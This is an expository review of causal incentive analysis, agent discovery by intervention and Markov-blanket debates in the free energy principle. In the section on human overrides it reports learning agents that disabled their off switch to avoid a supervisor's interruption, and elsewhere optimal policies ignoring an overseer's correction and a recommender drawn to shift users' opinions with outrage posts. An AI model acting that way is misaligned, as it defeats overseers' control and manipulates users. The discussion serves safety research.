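Sometimes the graph alone shows that an observation is worthless. Everitt and colleagues prove an exact criterion for graphs with one decision. An agent can safely ignore an observation if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, that observation carries no further information about the utilities that the decision can affect. If the graph doesn't guarantee this, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the observation valuable. In their university example, where a model predicts applicants' grades, the criterion rules out any value for gender but not for high school.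 In the mouse example, it doesn't rule out value for the smell, which is connected to the utility through the cheese's location. The smell is worthless in the 90% case because of the numbers, which the graph doesn't contain.

The value of an input can also depend on what else the agent observes. Suppose there are two lamps, each equally likely to be red or green, which match when the cheese is on the right and differ when it is on the left. One lamp alone gives no information about where the cheese is, but the two together show its location. Everitt and colleagues' proof uses a similar construction for observations that are connected to the utility only in this indirect way. An experimenter can find the link from each lamp to the mouse's decision by imposing the rule "go right if the lamps match", because changing either lamp then reverses the mouse's direction.

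Problems with several decisions are harder. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) prove a complete criterion for cases where the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Their procedure removes useless links one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. If two decisions both affect the utility and the agent observes the first when making the second, the graphical test keeps that link, even though it is worthless because the agent can fix the first decision in advance.

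Carey and colleagues study cases where the condition on earlier rules fails. In one example, an agent sees a coin before its first decision, but sees only that first decision before its second. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can use its first decision to record the coin's result, which raises its average earnings from 0.5 to 1. The paper proves that one part of an existing criterion for such cases is necessary, but leaves open whether the whole criterion is complete. Computing the value of perfect information can also be hard. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete, even for a decision-maker who never forgets anything.

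These criteria all start from a graph that already contains the information links, or they assess what a hypothetical link could be worth. An experimenter can't use them to find out whether a link exists. A link that does exist may also have no influence on behaviour, which can matter for safety. In an example from Carey and colleagues, some optimal policies ignore a human overseer's corrective instruction if no observation that carries it is worth using.

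A decision can also respond to something the agent doesn't observe. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if forcing that variable to some value would change the decision in at least one situation. In the grade example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, and the model uses the high school to predict the grade, so the prediction can respond to race even though race is not an input. When the leave-one-out test holds the high school fixed, changing race doesn't change the prediction, so the algorithm correctly draws no arrow from race to the prediction.

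### Disturbances

So far, every arrow into the decision has carried information, but some arrows don't. Suppose a strong draught sometimes knocks the mouse sideways as it sets off, and D records the direction it actually leaves in. Turning on the draught while holding everything else fixed changes D, so the leave-one-out test produces an arrow from the draught to the decision. If the mouse had no warning of the draught, that arrow is not an information link.

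Kenton and colleagues justify reading such arrows as information by assuming that agents behave optimally, since an optimal agent responds appropriately to any variable with an arrow into its decision. A mouse isn't behaving optimally if the draught blows it to the left when it would do better on the right.

The experimenter can also check for disturbances by imposing rules that ignore an input. A mouse can learn to go right whatever it smells, but no training will make it go right if the draught knocks it to the left. If D still varies with the draught under every rule, the experimenter can't impose "always go right". This violates the assumption that any deterministic rule is possible, so the theorem no longer guarantees a correct graph.

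The natural fix is to split D into two variables, the direction the mouse tries to go in and the direction it actually goes in. The arrow from the draught then points to the second variable, which is a chance variable. If the mouse can feel the draught coming and lean against it, the draught needs an arrow to both variables. This only works if the experimenter can measure what the mouse was trying to do. That is usually easier in a robot than in an animal, because the experimenter can record the command sent to the robot's motors.

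### When a human can override the agent

A human who overrides an agent's actions is a similar disturbance, and researchers have drawn the graph for this case in two ways. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly sees the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to this model a modification rule, which determines the action that takes place, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule could describe a human supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor.

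In Langlois and Everitt's diagram, an arrow runs from the modification rule to the agent's policy, which is a decision. Under the usual conventions, this arrow would mean that the agent observes the rule when it decides. But they point out that a learning algorithm doesn't need to see the rule. The algorithm learns from what happens during training, and different modification rules can lead it to different policies.

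Kenton and colleagues redraw the example so that, at each step t, the agent makes a decision D_t and a chance variable X_t represents the action after any override. The decision affects the next state only through X_t. The agent observes the state but not the override, so there is no information link from X_t to D_t. The diagram instead has an arrow from the mechanism that governs overrides to the mechanism for D_t, which is the agent's decision rule.

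A variant of the mouse example can show how much difference this makes. A handler replaces the ice and, on 75% of trials, puts the mouse in the square opposite the one it was heading for. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse has no sense of smell.

- A mouse that learned its rule before the handler arrived keeps going right, and gets the cheese 30% of the time.
- A mouse that has adapted to the handler goes left, and gets the cheese 70% of the time.
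- A mouse that sees a light before each trial on which the handler will step in can always end up on the right, and gets the cheese 90% of the time.

The adapted mouse has a rule that suits how often the handler steps in, but it can't tell which trials will be affected. Only the mouse with the light has an information link. The experimenter finds that link by imposing a rule such as "go left when the light is on" and switching the light on and off. The experimenter finds the arrow between mechanisms by changing how often the handler steps in and letting the mouse relearn.

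The term "visible" makes it easy to confuse having a chance to adapt to an intervention with observing a variable. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) calls an intervention "visible" to an agent if the agent has a chance to adapt its policy to it. A change in how often the handler steps in can therefore be visible to the mouse even though the mouse never sees the handler coming.

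Agents with the same observations can also differ in whether they adapt to overrides. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless it first disabled its off switch. All four learned policies that choose actions from the state. Q-learning and one version of the Sarsa algorithm left the switch alone. Another version of Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies that earn more reward. Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning, if it tries every action in every state often enough, learns the values that would be correct if nobody ever modified its actions. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to overrides. Such a learner doesn't, so the arrow from the override mechanism to its decision rule is missing.

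The redrawn graph is clearer, but it seems to cover fewer cases. Langlois and Everitt allow the override to depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act. In the redrawn graph, the decision affects the override only through the action chosen at that step. Representing such a supervisor would require adding an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism for overrides.

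### Does the choice of rules assume the answer?

One might object that the procedure is circular. The experimenter finds out what the mouse observes by imposing rules that use its observations, and someone has to decide which rules are allowed. Kenton and colleagues' assumption allows any deterministic function of a variable's direct causes, but a decision's direct causes are the agent's observations, which the experiment is supposed to discover.

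For example, a handler who can see the cheese could put the mouse on a lead and steer it towards the cheese on every trial. The mouse's direction would then depend on the cheese's location, so the test would produce an arrow from C to D, even though the information came from the handler and the mouse had not observed anything new.

Definitions of an intervention differ on whether it may change a variable's direct causes. Everitt and colleagues define a soft intervention as a new function of the same direct causes, which excludes the handler. Hammond and colleagues let the new rule have different direct causes. Mishra and colleagues treat adding and removing such dependencies as interventions, and use them to reveal information to an agent or hide it. In the job-market example, the firm's hiring software receives only the worker's education. An experimenter who may change the direct causes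 can impose the rule "hire only hard workers" and will then find an arrow from temperament to hiring, but the experimenter will have created that arrow by giving the software another input.

Much of the literature avoids the problem by stating the observations at the start. Carey and colleagues, for example, specify a set of "context variables" on which each decision may depend. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) describes work that uses an agent's behaviour to learn the causal structure of its environment. In its example of a smart sprinkler controller, the diagram already includes dashed arrows for what the controller observes. Stating the observations in advance is reasonable for a device whose designer knows which sensors are connected to it, but it doesn't help with a system that nobody designed.

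I think the objection is right about the theorem but less damaging to the experiment. The theorem requires the right set of rules to be available and can't establish that a given set is right.

However, the experimenter doesn't need to know the mouse's senses in advance. They can try training it to follow a smell, a faint sound or an ultraviolet mark, without steering it or giving it new equipment. If the mouse learns to follow the smell, it must be able to detect the smell. If it doesn't learn, that is weaker evidence that it can't, because the training may have been poor.

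Another approach is to leave the agent's rule alone and change what is at stake. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows conditions under which an analyst can recover a person's private information from their choices across many different decision problems. It assumes that this information doesn't depend on which problem the person faces.

For the mouse with the poor nose, the experimenter could make the cheese larger when it is on the left, while still putting it on the right 90% of the time. After a "left" smell, the odds are 6 to 1 that the cheese is on the right, and after a "right" smell they are 13.5 to 1. If the mouse values cheese in proportion to its size, it will follow the smell whenever the left-hand cheese is between 6 and 13.5 times as large as the right-hand one. The experimenter can also use these two switching points to work out how often the smell is correct.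 Their ratio is 2.25, which is (0.6 / 0.4)², so the smell must be correct 60% of the time.

Without such changes, choices reveal much less. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, ask when the frequencies of someone's actions could be explained by information they learned before acting, given their utilities and prior beliefs. A mouse that always goes right could have the poor nose or no nose at all. A mouse that goes left on up to 20% of trials could be acting on some information. To justify going left, the information must lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 50% or less, and this probability must still average 90% over all trials. Going left on 20% of trials is the most that any information could justify, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

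Changing the stakes avoids having to decide which rules the experimenter may impose, but it relies on the agent responding well to the new stakes. It also misses any observation that the graphical criterion rules out. In the university example, as long as the arrows in the graph stay the same, no change to how grades depend on schooling would make gender useful to an optimal model. But an engineer who replaced the model's rule with one that predicts higher grades for women would see that gender is among its inputs.

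## When do the labels come out wrong?

Someone who labels a game graph by hand can misidentify the decisions even when every arrow is right. Kenton and colleagues use their procedure to check the graphs of two machine-learning systems. They also describe two games for which the procedure produces the wrong graph.

### An actor-critic system with half of it missing

In an actor-critic system, the critic scores the available actions and the actor picks the one with the best score. Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. The left button turns a light green and the right button turns it red, and the reward is 10 for green and 2 for red. Once the critic has learned this, it scores left at 10 and right at 2, so the actor presses left.

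An engineer then swaps the wires, so that left gives red and right gives green. To test whether the critic's rule responds directly to the swap, the engineer fixes the actor's rule, say at pressing each button half the time. The critic does best when its score for the pressed button matches the reward, so its scores change to 2 for left and 10 for right.

To test the actor, the engineer holds the critic's scores at 10 for left and 2 for right. The actor's utility is the score of the button it presses, not the reward, so it keeps pressing left even though left now earns a reward of only 2. If the engineer lets both parts adapt, the critic relearns its scores and the actor switches to the right button. So the wiring affects the actor's rule only through the critic's rule.

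This system as a whole learns to press whichever button turns the light green, but incentive analysis doesn't show this if the critic is drawn as the only agent. That mistake is easy to make because picking the highest score looks more like a fixed calculation than a choice. With the action as a chance variable, the only path from the critic's scores to its utility runs through the score of the chosen action. The light and the reward are not on that path, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion, there is no incentive to control either of them. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis in 2019 because this apparently reasonable graph gives the wrong answer.

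The procedure labels the action a decision, which corrects the graph but not yet the safety analysis. The criterion covers only graphs with a single decision, and applying it to the actor and the critic separately would miss the incentive again. The actor's utility depends on the action and the scores, not on the light. The critic's scores affect the critic's utility through a path that doesn't include the light. The actor and critic influence the light jointly, and Kenton and colleagues say that a useful incentive concept for several agents would have to capture this joint influence.

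A coarser graph avoids the problem by leaving out the critic and keeping only the action, the light and the reward. When an engineer swaps the wires, there is now no critic to hold fixed, so the actor switches from left to right. The action is a decision, the reward is its utility, and the path between them runs through the light. The criterion then finds an incentive to control both the light and the reward, as one would expect.

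### A recommender that learns from past users

A similar indirect link is a problem for a proposed fix to recommender systems. A recommender rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. In their graph, the posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. By the criterion, then, the recommender has no incentive to change opinions.

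Whether that is correct depends on how the designers train the model. Suppose they use records of past sessions, each with ten posts. Users click on half of the neutral posts, or 5 per session. They click on only 40% of outrage posts at first, but the posts make them angrier as the session goes on, and they end up clicking on 7 out of 10. A model trained on these records predicts 7 clicks for outrage posts and 5 for neutral ones, so the recommender shows outrage posts.

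If outrage posts didn't make people angrier, past users would have clicked on 4 out of 10, the model would have predicted 4 clicks, and the recommender would show neutral posts. Its policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, although no arrow in the game graph shows this. In Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graph, a path runs from the mechanism for opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. They interpret this path as goal-directed influence on the user, because the recommender adapts to how its posts affect people.

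The predictions also adapt, but the algorithm doesn't label them a decision, because the arrow from the opinion mechanism fails the decision test. Only that test excludes the arrow, which passes the utility test because nothing in this graph is downstream of the user's later opinions. The predictions change because the training data changes, not because of their own effects.

Everitt and colleagues had warned about this problem. They say the model must predict what the original user would click on, without the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One way to do this is to train it on posts that users see individually. In the example, such a model would predict 4 clicks out of 10 for outrage and 5 for neutral posts, so the recommender would show neutral posts. However, the game graph looks the same for both ways of training.

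Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule has incoming arrows. This assumption is often reasonable for physical processes but seems much less safe for systems with several learned components, because the mechanism of a spam filter or a learned reward model also depends on whatever produced its training data.

Another approach is to change what the recommender maximises. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. They train the agent to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. In the example, the designers could choose the neutral feed as a default and score outrage posts by how often people would click on them if their opinions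 had developed under that feed. If people would click 4 times out of 10, the recommender shows neutral posts.

This removes the incentive to change opinions, but the posts may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues' method therefore requires opinions to be fairly robust to unintended influence. They also note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the designers would have to rely on a model of how users change.

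### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

The procedure's own failures come from games that violate the assumption about how decisions and utilities group into agents. One example is an assistance game, in which a human knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Suppose the human wants either tea or coffee and can only point left or right, and the human and robot each score 1 if the robot brings the drink the human wants. If the experimenter changes which drink scores, both the human's and the robot's decision rules can change. Terminal edges therefore run from the shared utility to both rules, and the algorithm assigns both decisions to a single agent.

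Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct in this case and only the grouping is wrong. The grouping matters because the point of an assistance game is that the robot doesn't know what the human wants, whereas the merged graph shows one agent that knows its own preference at some moves and has forgotten it at others.

They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the two. Hammond and colleagues say an agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a loop. The drinks example has such a loop, because the best way to point depends on how the robot interprets pointing, and the best interpretation depends on how the human points. That could be a sign of two agents.

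However, the same loop occurs in Carey and colleagues' example of a forgetful agent that uses its first decision to record a coin's result for its second. The condition would split this agent into two. If a human and a robot coordinate perfectly, it seems these experiments can't distinguish them from a single agent with a bad memory.

The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake. If one person chooses a lunch and a savings account, and the choices affect separate utilities, the algorithm finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this as a simplification because no experiment of this kind could show that the same agent makes two independent decisions.

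In their other example, the procedure misses an agent altogether, because the agent's action affects somebody else's utility but not its own. Suppose a farmer puts seed in either the north or the south field each morning, and wants a bird to go to the north field, where it will eat pests. The bird flies to one of the fields before it can see where the seed is, so on any one day the seed has no effect on where it goes. But the bird learns from experience, so if the farmer always puts the seed in the north field, the bird will usually go there.

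If the pests move to the south field for good, a sensible farmer moves the seed and waits for the bird to follow. But the leave-one-out test holds every other mechanism fixed, including the bird's decision rule. If the bird goes north whatever the farmer does, the farmer gains nothing by moving the seed. The farmer's rule then doesn't respond to the pests, so the algorithm labels both the placing of the seed and the pest control as chance variables and identifies only the bird as an agent.

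The assumptions also exclude the farmer's strategy. They allow agents to respond to one another's rules, but not to choose a rule in order to influence another agent's rule. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to choose rules this way.

Decision theorists study a more extreme version, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism for the prediction. Causal decision theory treats the contents of the box as settled and recommends taking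 both boxes. Functional decision theory evaluates the whole decision rule, including its effect on the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed box.

An agent that reasoned in the functional way would also put the seed in the north field. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect their source code.

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, has the same limitation. It measures how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming the behaviour is directed at a goal than by guessing at random. The paper proves that MEG is always zero if the action can't affect the goal, as with the farmer on a single day. A graph that covered several days would help both methods, because today's seed affects where the bird goes tomorrow.

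### Weaker conditions, and agents that don't optimise

Under the milder conditions that Kenton and colleagues give, the algorithm finds every decision but may also find some false ones. The farmer's graph doesn't meet these conditions, because the placing of the seed doesn't affect the farmer's utility. An experiment that only grits the mouse's ice doesn't meet them either, because gritting the ice never changes the mouse's best rule. The human and the robot can meet them all, so the algorithm finds their decisions and is wrong only about who makes them.

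An agent that doesn't optimise can be harder to find. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents that "satisfice", meaning that they accept any rule close enough to the best one. Suppose the mouse accepts any rule whose chance of getting the cheese is within 50 percentage points of the best rule's. When the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going left gets the cheese 70% of the time and going right gets it 30% of the time. The difference is 40 points, so the mouse may keep going right, like the wind-up toy.

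If the experimenter also removes the ice and always puts the cheese on the left, going left always gets the cheese and going right never does, so the mouse has to switch. Extreme interventions can therefore reveal an agent that milder ones would miss.

Occasional mistakes are less of a problem. A mouse that goes the better way on 80% of trials will switch from going mostly right to going mostly left when the cheese moves, and the test detects any change in the distribution. But the algorithm gives this mouse the same label as a perfect one, while their MEG scores differ. In a version of the example where the mouse sees the cheese first, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score of 0.19 to a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

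A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The discovery procedure has a similar ambiguity, because this mouse's rule also flips when the cheese moves. The algorithm would label getting the cheese as the mouse's utility, even though the mouse avoids the cheese.

Agents that switch between equally good rules can cause both kinds of error. A mouse that changes direction for no reason during the decision test can make the algorithm miss a decision. In the utility test for the mouse's position, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, so the mouse again has no reason to prefer either direction. If it happens to change direction when the ice changes, but keeps its rule in the decision test, the algorithm wrongly labels its position a utility.

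In Hammond and colleagues' framework, an arrow into a decision rule means that the set of acceptable rules changes, not just the rule the agent picks. For an indifferent mouse, every rule is acceptable both before and after the change, so there is no arrow. This works in theory, but an experimenter sees only the rule the mouse settles on and would have to repeat each test many times to estimate the whole set. As Mishra and colleagues note, the arrows between mechanisms reflect assumptions about how agents choose their rules. A wrong assumption can therefore put wrong arrows in the graph.

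### Natural selection and markets

The procedure might also label something a decision when nobody decided it. Suppose hares live on snow, where white ones survive more often than dark ones. If the snow disappears permanently, dark hares survive more often, and after many generations most hares are dark. The mechanism for colour has responded to the mechanism for survival. If the experimenter then protects all hares equally, colour no longer affects survival, so selection on colour stops and this response disappears. The arrow passes both tests, so the algorithm labels a hare's colour a decision and its survival a utility.

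Hares don't choose their colour. Kenton and colleagues assume that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, but this doesn't rule out mislabelling colour as a decision. That label is wrong only if colour isn't a decision, and in that case the hares violate the assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The paper's informal definition is more useful because it defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. The population under selection would adapt but a single hare wouldn't, so it seems reasonable to call the label a true positive for the population and a false positive for the hare. Even for the population, the tests could fail in practice, because when colour doesn't affect survival, it can drift by chance in a small population, much as an indifferent mouse might switch direction for no reason.

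The algorithm can label a market price either a decision or a chance variable. Suppose the price of wheat rises after every day of shortage and falls after every day of surplus. If harvests shrink permanently, the price settles at a higher level, as though someone had set it to balance supply and demand. To apply the decision test, the experimenter makes buyers and farmers trade fixed amounts whatever the price. The price can no longer affect the shortage, but it still rises after a shortage and falls after a surplus. The arrow therefore fails the test, and the algorithm labels the price a chance variable. This seems right, because the price reacts to shortages whether or not its reaction affects them.

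Now suppose that shopkeepers set prices by habit and that unprofitable shops close. The surviving shops' prices will come to suit customers' sensitivity to price, even if no shopkeeper changes a price. If the experimenter makes profit independent of price, whether a shop closes no longer depends on what it charges, and the surviving shops' prices stop responding to customers' sensitivity. The algorithm therefore labels price a decision and profit a utility, as it did with the hares' colour and survival.

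For someone analysing data from such a system, the link between mechanisms may matter more than the label. Many machine-learning methods assume that mechanisms are independent, and Kenton and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when agents help to produce the data, as with sociological data. The same methods would go wrong on the hares and the shops, whether or not we label colour and price as decisions.

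## How are boundary states labelled active or sensory?

Kenton and colleagues identify decisions by experiment. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators instead divide a system into an inside, an outside and a boundary. They call each part of the boundary "active" or "sensory" depending on which side influences it.

The labels "active" and "sensory" come from Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, the principle is that if a thing maintains a boundary with its surroundings, we can describe its inside as if it were inferring what is happening outside. Friston treats the boundary as a Markov blanket, so the inside and outside are independent once the boundary's state is known.

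### Four groups of states

The theory describes systems that change continuously. Each state has a drift, which is the rate at which it would change without noise. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, sort the states into four groups by what their drift can depend on:

| Group | Drift can depend on | Drift can't depend on |
|---|---|---|
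| External | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Sensory | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Active | sensory, active, internal | external |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal | external |

This pattern is called sparse coupling because the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary. In the paper's example of a single-celled organism, the cell membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

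The rows for external and sensory states are the same. A state is sensory because of its effects, since sensory states, unlike external ones, can directly influence active and internal states. In the table, sensory states can also directly influence external states. Friston and colleagues accept this, and say that people act on the world through their sense organs.

A state that both the inside and the outside influence doesn't fit anywhere in the table. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both the weather and blood flow. If blood flow is an internal state, skin temperature is neither sensory nor active, but it becomes sensory if blood flow near the surface is counted as an active state.

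Published definitions differ in how much they require. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, requires only that external states don't influence active states and that internal states don't influence sensory states. A boundary state that neither side influences would meet both the active and the sensory condition. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, also require sensory states to influence internal states and active states to influence external states.

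Hipólito and colleagues give a second version for causal graphs. It labels the direct causes of the internal states sensory, and labels both their direct effects and the other causes of those effects active. This version can disagree with the table. For example, it labels the draught that knocks the mouse sideways as it sets off active, because the draught affects the mouse's direction, which the mouse's brain also affects. But the table labels the draught sensory, because the weather influences it and the mouse's brain doesn't.

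The labels can also sound odd. When Hipólito and colleagues apply them to an experiment on a single neuron, the electrophysiologist is external, the injected current is sensory, the ion channels are internal and the membrane voltage is active. They stress that "active" and "sensory" are only names for statistical constructs, which leaves open whether the names indicate agency.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, is the most permissive. It uses only three groups (inside, boundary and outside) and lets the boundary's drift depend on all of them. Skin temperature then belongs to the boundary without further argument, but nothing in this grouping makes it active or sensory.

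### Boundaries that leak

Real boundaries are rarely perfect, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a version that measures how far they fall short. Time moves in steps, and the state of the world at step t has four parts: the inside Vₜ (for "viscera"), the active boundary Aₜ, the passive boundary Pₜ and the environment Eₜ. The inside mainly controls the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. Critch measures leakage in each direction with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is how much Y tells someone about X if they already know Z:

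infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration is zero if the environment does not help predict the next state of the inside and the active boundary, given their present state and that of the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the same in the other direction. Taking the average or maximum over time gives a single score for each.

Suppose a fair coin flip sets a microbe's environment to 0 or 1 on each step. A separate fair flip normally sets its internal state, but a hole in the membrane makes the internal state copy the environment's last flip on one step in ten. The internal state then matches that flip 55% of the time, and the infiltration is about 0.007 bits per step. If it copied the environment on every step, the infiltration would be 1 bit per step.

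"Directed" describes this version well because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence, whereas an ordinary Markov blanket treats the two sides symmetrically. Critch allows an active boundary to be slightly passive and a passive boundary to be slightly active, so skin temperature would go to whichever side controls it more. The label is less clear for a feature that both sides control equally.

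The scores also depend on which histories of the world one considers. If the environment never changes, infiltration is zero however many holes the membrane has, because a constant carries no information. A low score is therefore meaningful only if the environment varied in ways that could have got through the membrane.

### A ring and a chain

Does sparse coupling guarantee that the boundary is a Markov blanket? A small example shows that it doesn't. Let e, s, i and a be one external, one sensory, one internal and one active state. Each decays towards zero at unit rate and receives independent noise with variance 2 per unit of time (in matrix form, the noise covariance is 2I). In the first system, influence goes round in a ring, from e to s to i to a and back to e, and each link has a gain of 0.5:

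de/dt = −e + 0.5a + noise

ds/dt = −s + 0.5e + noise

di/dt = −i + 0.5s + noise

da/dt = −a + 0.5i + noise

The system settles into a steady state in which the four values have a joint normal distribution. If M is the matrix of decay rates and gains, the covariance matrix Σ solves

MΣ + ΣMᵀ + 2I = 0

For a normal distribution, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse of Σ is zero. In the ring, this inverse is −(M + Mᵀ)/2, which gives:

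| | e | s | i | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| s | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| i | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| a | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |

The entry for e and i is zero, so once s and a are known, the external state gives no further information about the internal state. The boundary is therefore a Markov blanket.

If we remove the link from a back to e, we get an open chain, and we can raise the other gains to 1. (A ring with gains of 1 would never settle, because the feedback would cancel the decay.) The coupling is still sparse, since e affects i only through s. The covariance of e and i is now 0.25, and s and a together account for 0.273, so the covariance given s and a is 0.250 − 0.273 = −0.023. The inside and outside are not quite independent given the boundary, so the boundary is not a Markov blanket.

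The dependence arises because the internal state reflects past values of s, which can't be determined from the present value alone. Suppose s is 1 now. If e is high, it is pushing s up, so s was probably lower a little earlier. The internal state has been following that lower value, so it is probably lower too. The leftover covariance is therefore negative, even though every link in the chain is positive.

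The chain's leftover covariance is also small, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.026. With gains of 0.5, as in the ring, it would be only −0.003. But closing the ring isn't enough to remove it. The ring's leftover covariance was exactly zero because its gains were equal. If the two links into the inside (e to s and s to i) keep a gain of 0.5 and the two links out of it (i to a and a to e) have a gain of 1, the leftover covariance is −0.019.

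Critch's leakage scores don't have this problem. If one updates the ring and the chain in small discrete steps, infiltration and exfiltration are zero in both, whatever the gains. The scores test for direct influence by measuring how much the outside helps to predict the inside's next state given its present one, whereas a Markov blanket at steady state concerns a single snapshot.

### The technical critiques

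Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston's original formulation defined the blanket by the pattern of influences, while later ones defined it by conditional independence at steady state. They proved that neither definition implies the other, using systems with the same four states, unit decay and noise as the ring and the chain.

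In one of their examples, every influence that the four-way table allows between different groups has a strength of −2/3. Given the boundary, the inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15, much larger than in the chain. In the other example, the inside and outside each directly influence the other's side, through four forbidden links of about −0.08 each. They are still exactly independent given the boundary, because the direct links happen to cancel the dependence that the indirect ones create. Someone with only snapshots of this system would find a perfect Markov blanket and wrongly conclude that no direct influence crossed it.

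Biehl and colleagues also question whether "sensory" and "active" are sensible names in some systems. At steady state, a system's drift has one part that heads towards more probable states and another, called solenoidal flow, that circulates among equally probable ones. Some versions of the theory assume that solenoidal flow doesn't connect the boundary to the inside or the outside. Biehl and colleagues show that if the coupling is also sparse, this assumption forces the four groups of states into a line: external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states then can't directly influence internal ones, and active states can't directly influence external ones.

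Friston and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows solenoidal flow between external and sensory states and between active and internal states, but not between the two pairs. This lets sensory states influence internal ones directly again. They also show that sparse coupling gives a Markov blanket, but only under a stricter definition than the one in the table. The direct influence of one state on another is a sum of several terms, and the stricter definition requires every term to be zero, not just the total.

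The ring doesn't meet this stricter definition. The direct influence of e on i is zero because two terms, −0.0625 and +0.0625, cancel. Friston and colleagues say they are excluding such edge cases. But one of the terms that must be zero is zero only if the two states are conditionally independent, so their definition already contains much of the conclusion. The definition also doesn't help someone who knows only which states influence which.

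Their paper also gives a statistical recipe for assigning the labels, but its results for the ring differ from those in the table. The recipe labels the Markov blanket of the internal states "active", then labels the blanket of the internal and active states together "sensory". In the ring, the blanket of i consists of s and a, so both are labelled active. The external state e is then labelled sensory, leaving no external states.

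Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied weakly coupled linear systems, which they consider the simplest that could display the required behaviour. They found that a Markov blanket and the required limits on solenoidal flow occur together only in a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet both conditions can't have the asymmetries between perception and action that one expects in living things. The ring shows a mild version of this, since making the links out stronger than the links in was enough to break its blanket.

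Aguilera and colleagues also dispute the step from a blanket to inference. Some presentations of the theory treat the average drift of the external state, given the boundary, as the rate at which the average external state changes. These can be very different even in the ring, where the average external state given the boundary is 0.25(s + a). If s and a are both 1, this average is 0.5, and the average drift of e is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. But s and a are each falling at an average rate of 0.75, so the average external state is falling at 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

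More recent versions are limited to the claim that the system looks as if it is performing inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do.

### The replies

Two replies to Aguilera and colleagues concede part of the critique. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discuss the ambiguity about average drift in earlier papers, but argue that the critics misinterpret how free energy relates to surprisal, a measure of how improbable a state is. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, agrees that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the theory is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He doesn't think this is fatal to the theory, and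 conjectures that a version based on paths would restore its explanatory power.

A path is the whole history of a state over some period. Friston and colleagues show that if coupling is sparse in the table's sense, the internal and external paths are independent given the boundary's path and the starting states. The proof doesn't require a steady state or any condition on solenoidal flow. The result holds for the chain too, because the leftover dependence came from not knowing the earlier values of s, which its path includes.

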